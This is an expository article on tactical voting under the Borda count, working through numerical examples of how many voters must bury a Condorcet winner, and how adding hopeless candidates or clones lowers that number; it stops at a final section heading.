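# Burying a front-runner under the Borda count: how few voters can defeat a Condorcet winner

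## The Borda count, the Condorcet winner and what it means to bury a candidate

The Borda count is a method of electing one winner from ballots on which voters rank all the candidates. With m candidates, each ballot gives m−1 points to its first choice, m−2 to its second, and so on down to 0 for its last. The candidate with the highest total wins. The method is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician who presented it to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1770 and published it in 1784. It is appealing because it uses the whole of each ranking, whereas an ordinary election uses only the first choice. But this also means that voters who fear a strong rival to their favorite can lower that rival's total by ranking the rival last, whatever they really think. The seriousness of this weakness depends largely on how many voters must do this to change the result.

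### Points and pairwise votes

The worked example in Borda's memoir has 21 voters and three candidates.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 7 | A, C, B |
| 7 | B, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, A |

A gets 2 points from each of eight voters and none from the other thirteen, for a total of 16. B has seven first places and seven second places, for 21 points. C has only six first places but fourteen second places, and wins with 26. In *On elections by ballot*, Borda gave 3, 2 and 1 points instead of 2, 1 and 0, so his totals were 37, 42 and 47. The extra point per ballot adds 21 to every total and does not change the order. Borda's complaint about ordinary elections was that if the voters had simply named a favourite, A would have won with eight votes, although thirteen of the 21 put A last.

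Borda argued for equal steps between places because a ranking doesn't show how much better a voter thinks one candidate is than the next. A voter who ranks B between A and C may think B is nearly as good as A or hardly better than C.

The same totals come out of a quite different count. A ballot that ranks a candidate in place k gives that candidate m−k points, and exactly m−k candidates stand below that place. Each point therefore corresponds to one opponent whom the voter ranks lower. Write N(c, d) for the number of voters who rank c above d. Adding up all the ballots gives

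score of c = the sum of N(c, d) over every opponent d.

In Borda's example the pairwise votes are as follows, and each row adds up to the score already found.

| | Ranked above A | Ranked above B | Ranked above C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| B | 13 | – | 8 | 21 |
| C | 13 | 13 | – | 26 |

Borda proved this equivalence. He recommended the ranked ballot only because it is quicker than holding a separate election for every pair. Every ballot carries the same total of m(m−1)/2 points, so a tactical voter cannot take points from one candidate without giving them to another.

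### The Condorcet winner

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who would beat every other candidate in a one-on-one majority vote. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and fellow academician. In the election above, C is the Condorcet winner, beating A and B by 13 votes to 8 each. Barnett points out in *The French Connection*, a history of the two men's work on voting, that Borda did not comment on this.

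Some elections have no such candidate. If one voter ranks A, B, C, another B, C, A and another C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Where a Condorcet winner does exist, the Borda count may still elect somebody else, even if everyone votes honestly. Five voters are enough to show it:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |

A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner, and a majority of voters also rank A first. But B wins the Borda count, with 7 points to A's 6 and C's 2. Counted pairwise, A's score is 3 + 3, while B's is 2 + 5 because all five voters prefer B to C. The Borda count depends on the margin of each pairwise contest, which the Condorcet criterion ignores, so B's unanimous victory over a weak candidate, C, outweighs its narrow defeat by A.

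Condorcet published an example with 81 voters in 1785. A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, yet B wins the Borda count with 109 points to A's 101. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, while B has 39 first and 31 second. Any points scale that gives more for first place than for second, and nothing for last, therefore puts B ahead of A.

Whether this counts against Borda is still disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* entry sets out the best-known reply, by the mathematician Donald Saari. The 81 ballots include 30 that form a perfect cycle (ten each of A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) and three that form the opposite cycle. In each set, every candidate is ranked first, second and third equally often, so Saari argues that the ballots in it should cancel out. The remaining 48 ballots favour B over A by 28 to 20. The central question is whether such tied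 groups should affect the result. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no rule can both ignore them and always elect a Condorcet winner.

When voters rank the candidates honestly, a Condorcet winner can lose the Borda count but can never come last. With n voters and m candidates, a Condorcet winner gets more than n/2 votes against each of the m−1 opponents, and so more than n(m−1)/2 points in total, which is the average score. A Condorcet winner can still come second to last. Peter Fishburn showed in 1974 that for any number of candidates from three upwards, there are elections in which all but one of the other candidates outscore the Condorcet winner under every points scale.

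In all these cases the voters are honest, and the method still does not elect the majority's candidate. Burying can also defeat a Condorcet winner who would have won if every voter had been honest.

### Burying and compromising

Voters bury a candidate when they rank a rival lower than they honestly would, to help a candidate they prefer win. They compromise when they rank an acceptable candidate higher than they honestly would, to keep a worse one from winning. The economist James Green-Armytage, who uses both terms throughout his work on tactical voting, credits them to Blake Cretney, the author of a defunct website on voting methods.

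Green-Armytage, in *Voting methods*, illustrates both with a voter who honestly prefers R to S and S to T. In Borda points, the possible ballots look like this:

| Ballot | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: R, S, T | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Burying S: R, T, S | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Compromising on S: S, R, T | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The burying voter wants to elect R and sees S as the obstacle. R already gets the maximum from this voter, so the ballot can't help R directly, but it moves a point from S to T, the candidate the voter likes least. This may help elect T. The compromising voter has given up on R and wants to keep T out. This voter's ballot gives R, the voter's favourite, one point less, which may cause R to lose an election that R could have won.

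Which tactic pays depends on the voting rule as well as on the electorate. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, puts one set of preferences through two rules. Call the candidates W, X and C, and let 100 voters rank them as follows:

| Voters | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| 49 | X, W, C |
| 24 | W, X, C |
| 24 | W, C, X |
| 3 | C, W, X |

Under plurality, where each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, X leads with 49 votes to 48 for W and 3 for C. The three supporters of C can compromise by voting for W, who then wins with 51. Nobody can gain by burying under plurality, because only first choices count.

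Under the Borda count the honest winner is W, with 148 points to 122 for X and 30 for C. W is also the Condorcet winner, by 51 to 49 against X and 97 to 3 against C. Now suppose that the 49 voters who favour X all bury W, voting X, C, W. W falls to 99 points, C rises to 79, and X wins with the same 122 points as before. (Whether all 49 were needed is a matter for the next section.)

Throughout, W is the front-runner, the candidate who wins if everyone votes honestly. In the worked elections, W is also the Condorcet winner. X is the challenger, whom the tactical voters want to elect instead of W. A coalition is a group of voters who all prefer X to W and change their ballots together. The margin, D, is W's honest Borda score minus X's honest Borda score, here 148 − 122 = 26.

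The pairwise form of the score makes it possible to see where a margin comes from:

D = [N(W, X) − N(X, W)] + the sum, over every other candidate d, of [N(W, d) − N(X, d)].

In the example, 2 points of W's lead over X come from their direct contest (51 − 49), and the other 24 come from C, whom 97 voters rank below W and only 73 rank below X. Members of a coalition already rank X above W, so they can help X only by changing the contribution from C. After the burying, only 48 ballots rank W above C, and the contribution from C drops from +24 to −25. W finishes 23 points behind X, even though the same ballots still rank W above X by 51 to 49. With only two candidates, there would be no third candidate's contribution to change, so burying would be impossible.

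The tactical ballots also produce a cycle in which C beats W by 52 to 48, W beats X and X beats C. Anyone who had only these ballots would wrongly conclude that the election had no Condorcet winner.

Burying can also help a Condorcet winner, because the tactic targets whoever leads on points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with five voters and four candidates. C wins the honest Borda count with 10 points to A's 9, although A is the Condorcet winner, beating each of the others by three votes to two. One voter, whose honest ranking is A, C, B, D, submits A, B, D, C instead. C loses two points, and A wins by 9 to 8.

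### How often, and by how many

A single dishonest ballot can also pay off under voting rules other than the Borda count. For every non-dictatorial rule with three or more possible winners, there is some set of honest rankings at which at least one voter would get a better result by misreporting. This is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in 1973 and 1975.

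The theorem applies to rules that let voters submit any ranking and, as Gibbard (1973) specifies in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, leave nothing to chance. Electing the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot would escape the theorem, but the winner would then depend on chance. For practical purposes, every rule seriously considered for elections can be manipulated in some situations, so knowing that the Borda count can be manipulated tells us very little. It is more useful to ask how often voters can manipulate a rule and how many of them it takes.

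Since the 1970s, researchers have studied manipulation by single voters, who can seldom change the result in a large electorate, and by coalitions. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, gives the standard definition: an election is coalitionally manipulable if some group of voters could misreport their rankings and so elect someone they all prefer to the original winner, while the other ballots stay the same. The share of elections that are manipulable in this way measures how vulnerable a voting rule is. Durand interprets it both as the rule's exposure to tactical voting before an election and as how often, afterwards, some honest voters have reason for regret because they could have got a result they preferred.

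The definition sets no limit on the size of the coalition. An election counts as manipulable whether overturning it takes two voters in a hundred or 49 in perfect agreement. The definition also doesn't require that these voters know enough to try, or that they would want to. A rule can therefore work well enough in practice even if a high proportion of elections are manipulable, and the number of voters required must be counted separately.

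In this report, X must win outright, with a higher score than every other candidate. A coalition must therefore shift the difference between W and X by at least D + 1 points. In the 100-voter election, a shift of 26 points would only tie them. X must also stay ahead of the candidates who receive the points taken from W, such as C in that example, whose total rose from 30 to 79. Computer studies usually settle ties by a fixed rule instead. Durand, for example, breaks them in favour of the candidate with the lower number, so a tie is sometimes enough. The choice of convention makes little difference, because once X is level with W, one more burying voter puts X ahead.

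## A 60 to 40 election with three candidates: counting the voters needed

Suppose that 100 voters are choosing between W, X and a third candidate, C, whom nobody wants.

| Voters | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| 60 | W, X, C |
| 40 | X, W, C |

W gets 2 points from each of 60 voters and 1 point from each of the other 40, for a total of 160. X gets 60 + 80 = 140, and C gets nothing. W is the Condorcet winner, beating X by 60 to 40 and C by 100 to 0, and is also the first choice of a clear majority. The margin D is 20 points. (No published source lies behind this example or the other elections below that name no author. The figures are simple sums that a reader can check.)

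If some of the 40 voters bury W by ranking the candidates X, C, W, each of their ballots moves one point from W to C, and X's total stays at 140.

| Voters who bury W | W | X | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 140 | 0 | W |
| 10 | 150 | 140 | 10 | W |
| 20 | 140 | 140 | 20 | tie |
| 21 | 139 | 140 | 21 | X |
| 40 | 120 | 140 | 40 | X |

It takes 21 voters to elect X. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, note that a coalition's size can be expressed as a percentage of all voters or of those who share its interest. Here the coalition is 21% of the electorate but just over half of the 40 voters who prefer X to W. Under any rule that always elects a candidate with a majority of first choices, even all 40 could not have defeated W.

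After 21 voters have buried W, W still has 60 first places and beats X by 60 to 40 and C by 79 to 21. W is therefore still the Condorcet winner on the ballots as cast, but X wins the Borda count. In the previous section's 100-voter election, by contrast, burying produced a cycle that hid the Condorcet winner.

In that earlier election, 49 voters buried W to overcome a margin of 26 points, but 27 would have been enough. If the other 22 had voted honestly, W would have had 121 points, X 122 and C 57.

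### How far one voter can shift the result

With more than three candidates, a single voter can shift the result by more than one point. Suppose that a voter honestly ranks X g places above W. The honest ballot then gives X g points more than W. The widest gap that any ballot can create is m−1 points, with X first and W last. By switching to such a ballot, the voter therefore shifts the difference between X and W by

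(m−1) − g points.

This shift may come partly from raising X and partly from lowering W. With five candidates, a voter whose honest ranking is C, X, W, E, F can give X one more point by moving X to first place and take two points from W by moving W to last place. The total shift is three points, which agrees with the formula, since m is 5 and g is 1. In the terms of the previous section, this voter compromises on X and buries W on the same ballot.

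Voters who rank X directly above W have the most to contribute, because g is 1 and each of them can shift m−2 points. A voter who already has X first and W last can contribute nothing. Since nobody can shift more than m−2 points, a coalition that elects X outright must always have

more than D/(m−2) members.

In the 60 to 40 election, D/(m−2) is 20/1, so 21 voters are needed. The first whole number above D/(m−2) is the exact coalition size when enough voters rank X directly above W and no third candidate keeps X from winning. When too few voters do, the formula gives only a minimum, because the coalition must also include voters who rank X two places above W, then three, until their combined shift exceeds D.

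Pritchard and Wilson (2009) reach the same figure for large random electorates in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*. They prove that side-by-side voters are always the best recruits in such electorates. They give first place 1 point instead of m−1, so their coalition size is (m−1)/(m−2) times the gap between the two leaders, which is D/(m−2) in ordinary Borda points.

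### When a third candidate overtakes X

In the following election, the points taken from W put C ahead of X:

| Voters | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| 45 | X, W, C |
| 5 | W, X, C |
| 30 | W, C, X |
| 20 | C, W, X |

W has 135 points, X has 95 and C has 70. If enough of the 45 possible recruits bury W, the winner is C instead of X. By the formula, 41 tactical ballots should be enough to elect X, because W leads X by 40 points. They do lower W to 94, one point behind X, but they also raise C to 111. C takes the lead once 33 voters bury W, when the totals are 103 for C, 102 for W and 95 for X. The 45 voters honestly rank C last, so they have replaced their second choice with their third.

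No other number of tactical ballots would have elected X. An outright winner must score more than the average, n(m−1)/2, which is 100 here. X has 95, and the only voters who prefer X to W already rank X first, so they cannot raise its score. Pritchard and Wilson also require that X be able to reach the average score. They find that in large random electorates, a coalition roughly needs only to meet this condition and bring X's score level with W's.

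In other elections, a win by a third candidate is easy to rule out. Kondratev and Nesterov (2018), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, calculate how many voters must rank the same group of candidates at the top to guarantee that one of the group wins. For a group of two under the Borda count, the share must exceed (2m−3)/(2m), which is one half with three candidates and five-eighths with four. In the 60 to 40 election, after 21 voters have buried W, 79 of the 100 ballots still have W and X in the top two places. That is more than half, so C cannot win, whatever the other 21 ballots contain.

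With four or more candidates, the burying voters can also choose who receives W's points. They can split second place among different candidates, or put the most dangerous one just above W. Durand uses a similar method in a proof about the Borda count, where coalition members rank X first, W last, and the remaining candidates in the reverse of the order that the electorate tends to favour. The strongest of these remaining candidates then gets only one point from each tactical ballot.

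### The smallest group that can elect X

In the 60 to 40 election, all 60 of W's supporters rank X second, which is unusual and helps X a great deal. A voter who prefers W to X must give W at least one point more than X, and these voters give W exactly one point more, so no other honest ballots from them could be better for X.

Suppose, then, that x of the n voters prefer X, and that everyone else ranks X directly below W. The other n−x voters put W ahead by one point each. If all x voters put X first and W last, they put X ahead by m−1 points each. X wins if

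(m−1)x > n − x, which simplifies to x > n/m.

X therefore needs the support of just over 1/m of the electorate. With 100 voters, and W first on every ballot outside X's group, the totals around this threshold are as follows:

| Candidates | Voters for X, all burying W | W | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 134 | 133 |
| 3 | 34 | 132 | 134 |
| 4 | 25 | 225 | 225 |
| 4 | 26 | 222 | 226 |
| 10 | 10 | 810 | 810 |
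| 10 | 11 | 801 | 811 |

With four candidates, 26 voters can defeat a candidate whom the other 74 rank first, and with ten candidates, 11 voters can defeat one whom the other 89 rank first. The remaining candidates cannot win, because X ranks above each of them on every ballot and so finishes at least 100 points ahead.

Nearly all of a group this small must take part. If X's supporters honestly rank W second, the margin D is n − 2x. In the four-candidate election with 26 supporters of X, D is 48, so more than 48/2 voters must bury W, which means 25 of the 26. In the ten-candidate election, D is 78, and 78/8 is 9.75, so 10 of the 11 must bury W. With three candidates and 34 supporters, 33 must do so, whereas 21 were enough in the first example, where X had 40 supporters. Each voter who moves from X's side to W's widens the margin by two points and leaves one fewer supporter of X who can bury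 W.

### The guarantee for a majority favourite

The threshold also protects W from X when more than (m−1)/m of the voters prefer W to X, because the remaining voters, fewer than 1/m, cannot elect X however they fill in their ballots. Baharad and Nitzan (2003), in *The Borda rule, Condorcet consistency and Condorcet stability*, prove that in an honest election, a candidate whom at least (m−1)/m of the voters prefer to each rival wins the Borda count or ties for first place.

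At the threshold in Baharad and Nitzan's proof, (m−1)n/m voters prefer W, and each gives W a lead of at least one point over X, for a total of at least (m−1)n/m points. The remaining n/m voters can each give X a lead of at most m−1 points, which comes to the same total. They reach this maximum by all ranking X first and W last, as the burying voters do. Although Baharad and Nitzan assume honest voting, the guarantee also holds against burying because the proof already covers the worst ballots the minority could submit.

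A majority favourite needs two-thirds of first choices to be sure of winning the Borda count with three candidates, and three-quarters with four. The same authors had derived this threshold a year earlier. Kondratev and Nesterov show that no smaller share guarantees a win. For most of the other rules that they compare, including plurality and instant-runoff voting (which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places), more than half is enough.

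Their formula for points scales in general helps to explain the difference. If first place is worth s₁ points, second place s₂ and last place sₘ, a majority favourite needs a share of

(s₁ − sₘ) / [(s₁ − sₘ) + (s₁ − s₂)].

An opponent can reduce W's lead over X by at most s₁ − sₘ points, and a supporter of W who ranks X second adds s₁ − s₂ points to it. Under plurality both amounts are one point, and the share of voters needed to defeat W is one half. Under the Borda count an opponent can reduce the lead by m−1 points, and the supporter adds one.

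Borda found the same fraction when he asked how many votes a candidate must receive in an ordinary election to be certain of winning under his own method as well. He considered the worst case for the leading candidate, in which "the electors who did not give him first place would give him last" (translated by De Grazia, 1953, in *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System*) and the leader's supporters all rank the same rival second. His answer was more than two-thirds of the votes with three candidates, more than three-quarters with four, and unanimity when there are at least as many candidates as voters. According to the summary printed with the memoir, Polish law required unanimity to elect the king, and any Polish noble could be a candidate. Borda presented the result as a defect of ordinary elections. He treated the last-place rankings as honest opinions, but voters who wanted to defeat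 the leader could cast the same ballots deliberately.

Some modern authors regard the high threshold as an advantage. Baharad and Nitzan (2002), in *Ameliorating Majority Decisiveness through Expression of Preference Intensity*, treat it as a way to protect minorities without the bias towards the status quo that a two-thirds majority requirement usually creates. Nurmi, in *Assessing Borda's Rule and Its Modifications*, writes that a majority with a share α of the vote cannot be sure of getting its way if there are more than 1/(1−α) candidates, and concludes that a modest number of candidates is enough to prevent even large majorities from dominating.

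Whether this is protection or manipulation depends on what the minority really thinks. One of Nurmi's examples has eight voters, five of whom rank W, X, C and three X, C, W. X wins by 11 points to 10, although a majority put W first. If the three voters honestly consider W the worst candidate, there is a reasonable case for X, whom everybody ranks first or second. But if their honest ranking is X, W, C, then W should have won by 13 points to 11, and three voters have overruled five by burying W. The ballots are identical in both cases, so no one counting them could tell which had happened. The argument that the Borda count protects minorities therefore holds only if the minority votes honestly.

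The guarantee also assumes that the majority votes honestly. According to Baharad and Nitzan, a majority that coordinates its ballots needs (2m−2)/(3m−2) of the voters, or about 57% with three candidates.

### Elections in which burying fails

The threshold of 1/m is the lowest possible, and most elections are less favourable to X. In the 60 to 40 election, some of W's 60 supporters might honestly rank C second instead of X. If the 40 ballots for X stay the same, W's honest total remains 160, but X loses a point for each of them.

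| W voters who rank X second | X's honest score | Margin | Burying voters needed, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 140 | 20 | 21 |
| 50 | 130 | 30 | 31 |
| 41 | 121 | 39 | 40 |
| 40 | 120 | 40 | X cannot win outright |
| 0 | 80 | 80 | X cannot win |

For each W voter who moves X to last place, one more X voter has to bury W. Unless more than two-thirds of W's supporters rank X second, the tactic fails even if every X voter buries W. A challenger therefore needs broad support as a second choice, and a candidate whom 40 voters rank first and the other 60 rank last doesn't have it.

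The same reasoning works for any number of candidates, m. If X's supporters all rank X first and W last, and W's supporters put X an average of h places below W, X beats W when X's supporters make up more than h/(m−1+h) of the electorate. This threshold is 1/m when h is 1, and rises to one half when W's supporters all rank W first and X last. With ten candidates, if W's supporters rank W first, moving X from second place to third on their ballots raises the threshold from 10% to just over 18%. X then needs 19 supporters out of 100 voters, and beats W by 738 points to 729.

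Those 19 voters also have to be careful where they rank the candidate in between. Suppose all 81 supporters of W rank the same candidate, C, second, giving C 648 points. If the 19 tactical voters rank C just above W, C finishes with 667 and X wins. But if they rank C second, C gets another 152 points and wins with 800.

Voters who honestly rank W last also cannot bury W. If 10 of the 40 honestly rank X, C, W, then W's honest total is 150 instead of 160, and W leads X by only 10 points. Eleven of the other 30 can then elect X by burying W. In either version, X wins once 21 of the 40 rank W last, honestly or not.

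In other elections the recruits run out while W is still ahead. Pritchard and Wilson give an example with eight voters:

| Voters | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | W, C, X |
| 2 | W, X, C |
| 3 | X, C, W |
| 1 | C, W, X |

W has 9 points, X has 8 and C has 7. X is only one point behind, yet no coalition can elect X, because the three voters who prefer X to W already rank X first and W last. These three voters can still defeat W by compromising on C, whom they also prefer to W. If all three rank C first, X second and W last, C wins with 10 points to W's 9.

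## The same election with hopeless candidates added

In the 60 to 40 election, 21 voters had to bury W to elect X. Now suppose t more candidates join the race, and all 100 voters honestly rank them below W, X and C.

W and X still take the top two places on every honest ballot. With 3 + t candidates, first place is worth 2 + t points and second place 1 + t, so W has 160 + 100t points, X has 140 + 100t, and W still leads by 20. But a voter who moves W from second place to last now takes 1 + t points from W instead of one. X wins if more than 20/(1 + t) voters do this.

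| Hopeless candidates added | W's honest score | X's honest score | Points W loses per burying ballot | Burying voters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 140 | 1 | 21 |
| 1 | 260 | 240 | 2 | 11 |
| 4 | 560 | 540 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1060 | 1040 | 10 | 3 |
| 19 | 2060 | 2040 | 20 | 2 |
| 20 | 2160 | 2140 | 21 | 1 |

In the last row there are 23 candidates, so first place is worth 22 points and second place 21. W has 60 × 22 + 40 × 21 = 2160 points, and X has 40 × 22 + 60 × 21 = 2140. If one of X's 40 supporters ranks W last, W loses 21 points and falls to 2139, while X stays at 2140 and wins. C and the 20 newcomers each move up one place on that ballot and gain one point. C, the strongest of them, rises from 2000 to 2001. On the ballots as cast, W is still the first choice of 60 voters, beats X by 60 to 40 and beats everyone else by 99 to 1.

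A single voter is enough only because the electorate is small. With 100,000 voters divided in the same proportions, the margin is 20,000 points, and X needs 20,001 burying voters if no candidates are added. Adding twenty hopeless candidates reduces that to 953, just under 1% of the electorate. One voter is enough only if there are at least as many hopeless candidates as points in the margin. The first few additions make the most difference: one nearly halves the number of burying voters needed, and four cut it by about four-fifths.

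### Why the newcomers help the burying voters

By the pairwise formula for D, a newcomer changes the margin only if W and X get different numbers of votes against it. Feld and Grofman (1988) point out in *The Borda count in n-dimensional issue space* that it doesn't matter whether the newcomer is strong or weak. If everyone ranks it last, W and X both beat it by 100 to 0, and the margin stays the same.

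If k voters bury W, however, each newcomer subtracts k points from W's lead over X, and so does C. In the 23-candidate election, W gains a 20-point lead from the direct contest with X. If one voter buries W, C and the 20 newcomers each subtract one point from that lead, which leaves W one point behind.

The extra candidates therefore lengthen the ballot, but if everyone votes honestly, the winner and the margin between W and X stay the same. W's supporters would have no obvious reason to object to the nominations. Voters who know nothing about the newcomers can rank them in any order, as long as they all come below W and X.

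Long ballots also make burying less conspicuous. With 40 hopeless candidates, there are 43 places, and a voter can take the necessary 21 points from W by ranking W 23rd, near the middle. Burying is also safer, because one or two ballots can't bring a hopeless candidate close to X's score. In an earlier example, C won by accident because 33 voters had raised it at W's expense.

Adding candidates also lowers the previous section's threshold of 1/m. With 23 candidates, the threshold is five voters out of 100. With 101 candidates, one voter can defeat a candidate, W, whom the other 99 rank first. If those 99 rank X second, and the one voter ranks X first and W last, W gets 99 × 100 = 9900 points and X gets 99 × 99 + 100 = 9901.

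### When the newcomers are less than hopeless

W's margin over X stays at 20 only if honest voters rank the newcomers below both W and X. Suppose 20 of W's 60 supporters honestly place every newcomer between W and X, perhaps because the newcomers share some of W's policies. W still beats each newcomer by 100 to 0, but X beats each by only 80 to 20. Each newcomer now adds 20 points to the margin, which becomes 20 + 20t. A burying ballot still takes 1 + t points from W, so more than 20(1 + t)/(1 + t) = 20 voters must bury W for X to win. The minimum is therefore 21 for any value of t, so adding newcomers doesn't help X's supporters.

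Adding candidates can also shrink W's margin over X before anyone buries W, if some of X's supporters honestly rank a newcomer between X and W. A nominator who wants to make burying easier therefore needs candidates whom W's supporters won't prefer to X. Candidates whom nobody wants are a safe choice, which may help explain why the placeholder candidates in Kiribati's 1991 presidential nomination are of interest.

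W's supporters can also bury X. If one of them responds to the burying voter in the 23-candidate election by ranking X last, X loses 21 points and W wins again by 2139 to 2119. The added candidates increase the power of any voter willing to bury a rival, and W has more supporters than X. The table's figures assume that only X's supporters bury a rival.

This also assumes that a candidate loses a full point for each place they drop on a ballot. Nauru's Dowdall system gives 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, so a candidate moved from second place to last loses less than half a point, however many candidates run.

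Real newcomers will seldom be completely hopeless, but in simulations burying can succeed in more elections as candidates are added, even when their positions are random. Green-Armytage placed 99 voters and a varying number of candidates at random in a four-dimensional space of political positions, with voters preferring the candidates nearest to them. Burying alone could change the Borda winner in 29% of elections with three candidates and 59% with six. These figures include every election in which burying could work, however many voters it required.

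### Newcomers who change the result of an honest vote

Adding candidates can also change the Borda winner when nobody votes tactically. A common example places 11 voters at the whole-number positions from 0 to 10 on a political spectrum, with candidate A at 5¼ and B at 6¼. Each voter prefers the nearer candidate, so the voters from 0 to 5 choose A, who wins by 6 to 5.

Two more candidates, E and F, then enter at 8¼ and 10¼. The voters don't change their minds about anything, and their honest rankings are as follows:

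| Voters at position | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 (six voters) | A, B, E, F |
| 6 | B, A, E, F |
| 7 | B, E, A, F |
| 8 | E, B, F, A |
| 9 | E, F, B, A |
| 10 | F, E, B, A |

B now wins with 22 points to A's 21, while E has 17 and F has 6. A is still the Condorcet winner, beating B by 6 to 5. The change comes entirely from the voter at 7, who places E between B and A, and the voter at 8, who places F between them. Each of these ballots adds a point to B's lead over A. A tactical voter could get the same effect by ranking A below a newcomer, but these two voters sincerely prefer the newcomers they ranked above A.

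The new candidates have this effect because both are on B's side of the spectrum. If two more entered on the left, at 2¼ and ¼, A would win again by 36 to 35. Feld and Grofman prove that if every position along a line is available as an alternative, the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner are the same, located at the median voter's position. The problem in the 11-voter election arises because the list of candidates is lopsided, and whoever controls the list can make it so.

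The economist Peyton Young gave a second example in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988), with 100 voters and six candidates. The three leading candidates, a, b and c, each beat all three of the others in one-on-one votes. The table breaks down the leading candidates' points by opponent.

| Candidate | Points from contests among a, b and c | Points from the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
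| a | 51 + 54 = 105 | 58 + 60 + 62 = 180 | 285 |
| b | 49 + 68 = 117 | 56 + 52 + 58 = 166 | 283 |
| c | 46 + 32 = 78 | 70 + 66 + 75 = 211 | 289 |

With only the three leaders on the ballot, b would win, a would come second and c would come last. Adding the three weaker candidates reverses that order, so c wins and b falls to third, while a, the Condorcet winner, stays second. The order reverses because c beats the weaker candidates by wider margins than a and b do, and no tactical voting is needed. If all 100 voters had ranked the weaker three at the bottom, each leader would have gained 300 points from them and b would have kept its lead.

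Critics of the Borda count see such reversals as a serious defect, because a group's choice between two candidates shouldn't depend on who else is running. Kenneth Arrow made a version of this principle, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition of his impossibility theorem. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin replies that the condition is too strict because it prevents a voting rule from reflecting how strongly people prefer one option to another. He proposes a weaker condition that allows for this, and proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies it along with several other common requirements.

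On this view, the voter at 7 gives real information by placing E between B and A. That is a reasonable defence of the honest count, but the voter could give this information only because E ran. The defence also doesn't extend to burying, because a voter who puts 21 candidates between X and W may prefer X only slightly.

### Clones

Strategic nomination means entering or withdrawing candidates to change who wins. Much of the research on it concerns clones. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) defines a set of two or more candidates, but not the whole field, as clones if no voter ranks an outsider between any of them or level with one of them. Voters may disagree about which clone is best.

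Under plurality, clones usually harm each other. Tideman recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle and nominating her best friend, Charlotte, to divide her support. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Under the Borda count, a clone can help a candidate instead. If every voter ranks a clone immediately below X, X gains a point on every ballot, while W gains one only from voters who prefer W to X.

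One such clone is enough to reverse the 60 to 40 election. Call it X′. The 60 voters now rank W, X, X′, C, and the 40 rank X, X′, W, C. X gains 100 points and W gains 60, so X wins by 240 to 220 although everyone has voted honestly. The position of a single added candidate on the honest ballots makes all the difference:

| Where every voter ranks the newcomer | W | X | Honest winner | Burying voters X needs |
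|---|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | 160 | 140 | W | 21 |
| Last | 260 | 240 | W | 11 |
| Immediately below X | 220 | 240 | X | none |
| Immediately below W | 260 | 180 | W | more than the 40 available |

Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2011), in *Cloning in Elections*, calculate how many clones a candidate needs to win, counting a tie as a win and assuming that all voters rank the clones in the same order. For each rival who is ahead on points, they divide the rival's lead by the number of voters who prefer the candidate to that rival. The largest result, rounded up, is the number of extra clones required, and no other choice of candidates to clone would need fewer. In the 60 to 40 election, the result is 20/40, so one clone is enough. Under these assumptions, cloning can elect any candidate except one whom every voter ranks below the same rival.

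The result depends on how voters order the clones. Suppose that half of the voters rank X above X′ and half rank X′ above X. X and X′ then get 190 points each, and W wins with 220. For X to win, at least 81 of the 100 voters must rank it above its clone. Elkind and colleagues prove that when a Condorcet winner leads on points, a challenger who clones only itself can never be certain of winning, because the voters may split evenly between the clones. The most useful clone is therefore a plainly inferior one. Serais (2011), in *Manipulation of the Borda rule by introduction of a similar candidate*, calls it a "weak similar candidate" and works out when a losing candidate can win by introducing one.

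A challenger can avoid this uncertainty by cloning another candidate. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, three voters rank W, X, B, E and one ranks E, X, B, W. W leads X by 9 points to 8. If three clones replace B, X wins by 16 to 15, whatever order the voters put them in. Each extra copy of B adds four points to X but only three to W, because the fourth voter honestly ranks B above W.

Clones of a third candidate can even decide a contest between two others by accident. In one of Tideman's examples, 48 voters, again all honest, give one candidate 79 points and another 72. A clone of a third candidate then joins the race. The leader gains a point from each of the 15 voters who rank the leader above the clone, but the second candidate gains 31 points in the same way and wins 103 to 94.

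Cloning and burying can produce exactly the same ballots. Ignoring C, suppose X's supporters honestly rank X first, its clones next and W last. If the newcomers are hopeless candidates instead, the same voters can submit the same ranking by burying W. The thresholds are also the same. Green-Armytage proves that W defeats X and its clones in an honest vote only if W's supporters outnumber X's by more than k to one, where k is the number of candidates on X's side, including X. This is the (m−1)/m guarantee from the previous section, with m equal to k + 1. However, X's supporters all rank W last automatically when the newcomers are clones, whereas with hopeless candidates X needs enough voters who are willing to do so dishonestly. Lehtinen (2007) similarly treats introducing a new alternative and tactical voting by a coalition as separate forms of manipulation.

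### How far strategic nomination is a practical danger

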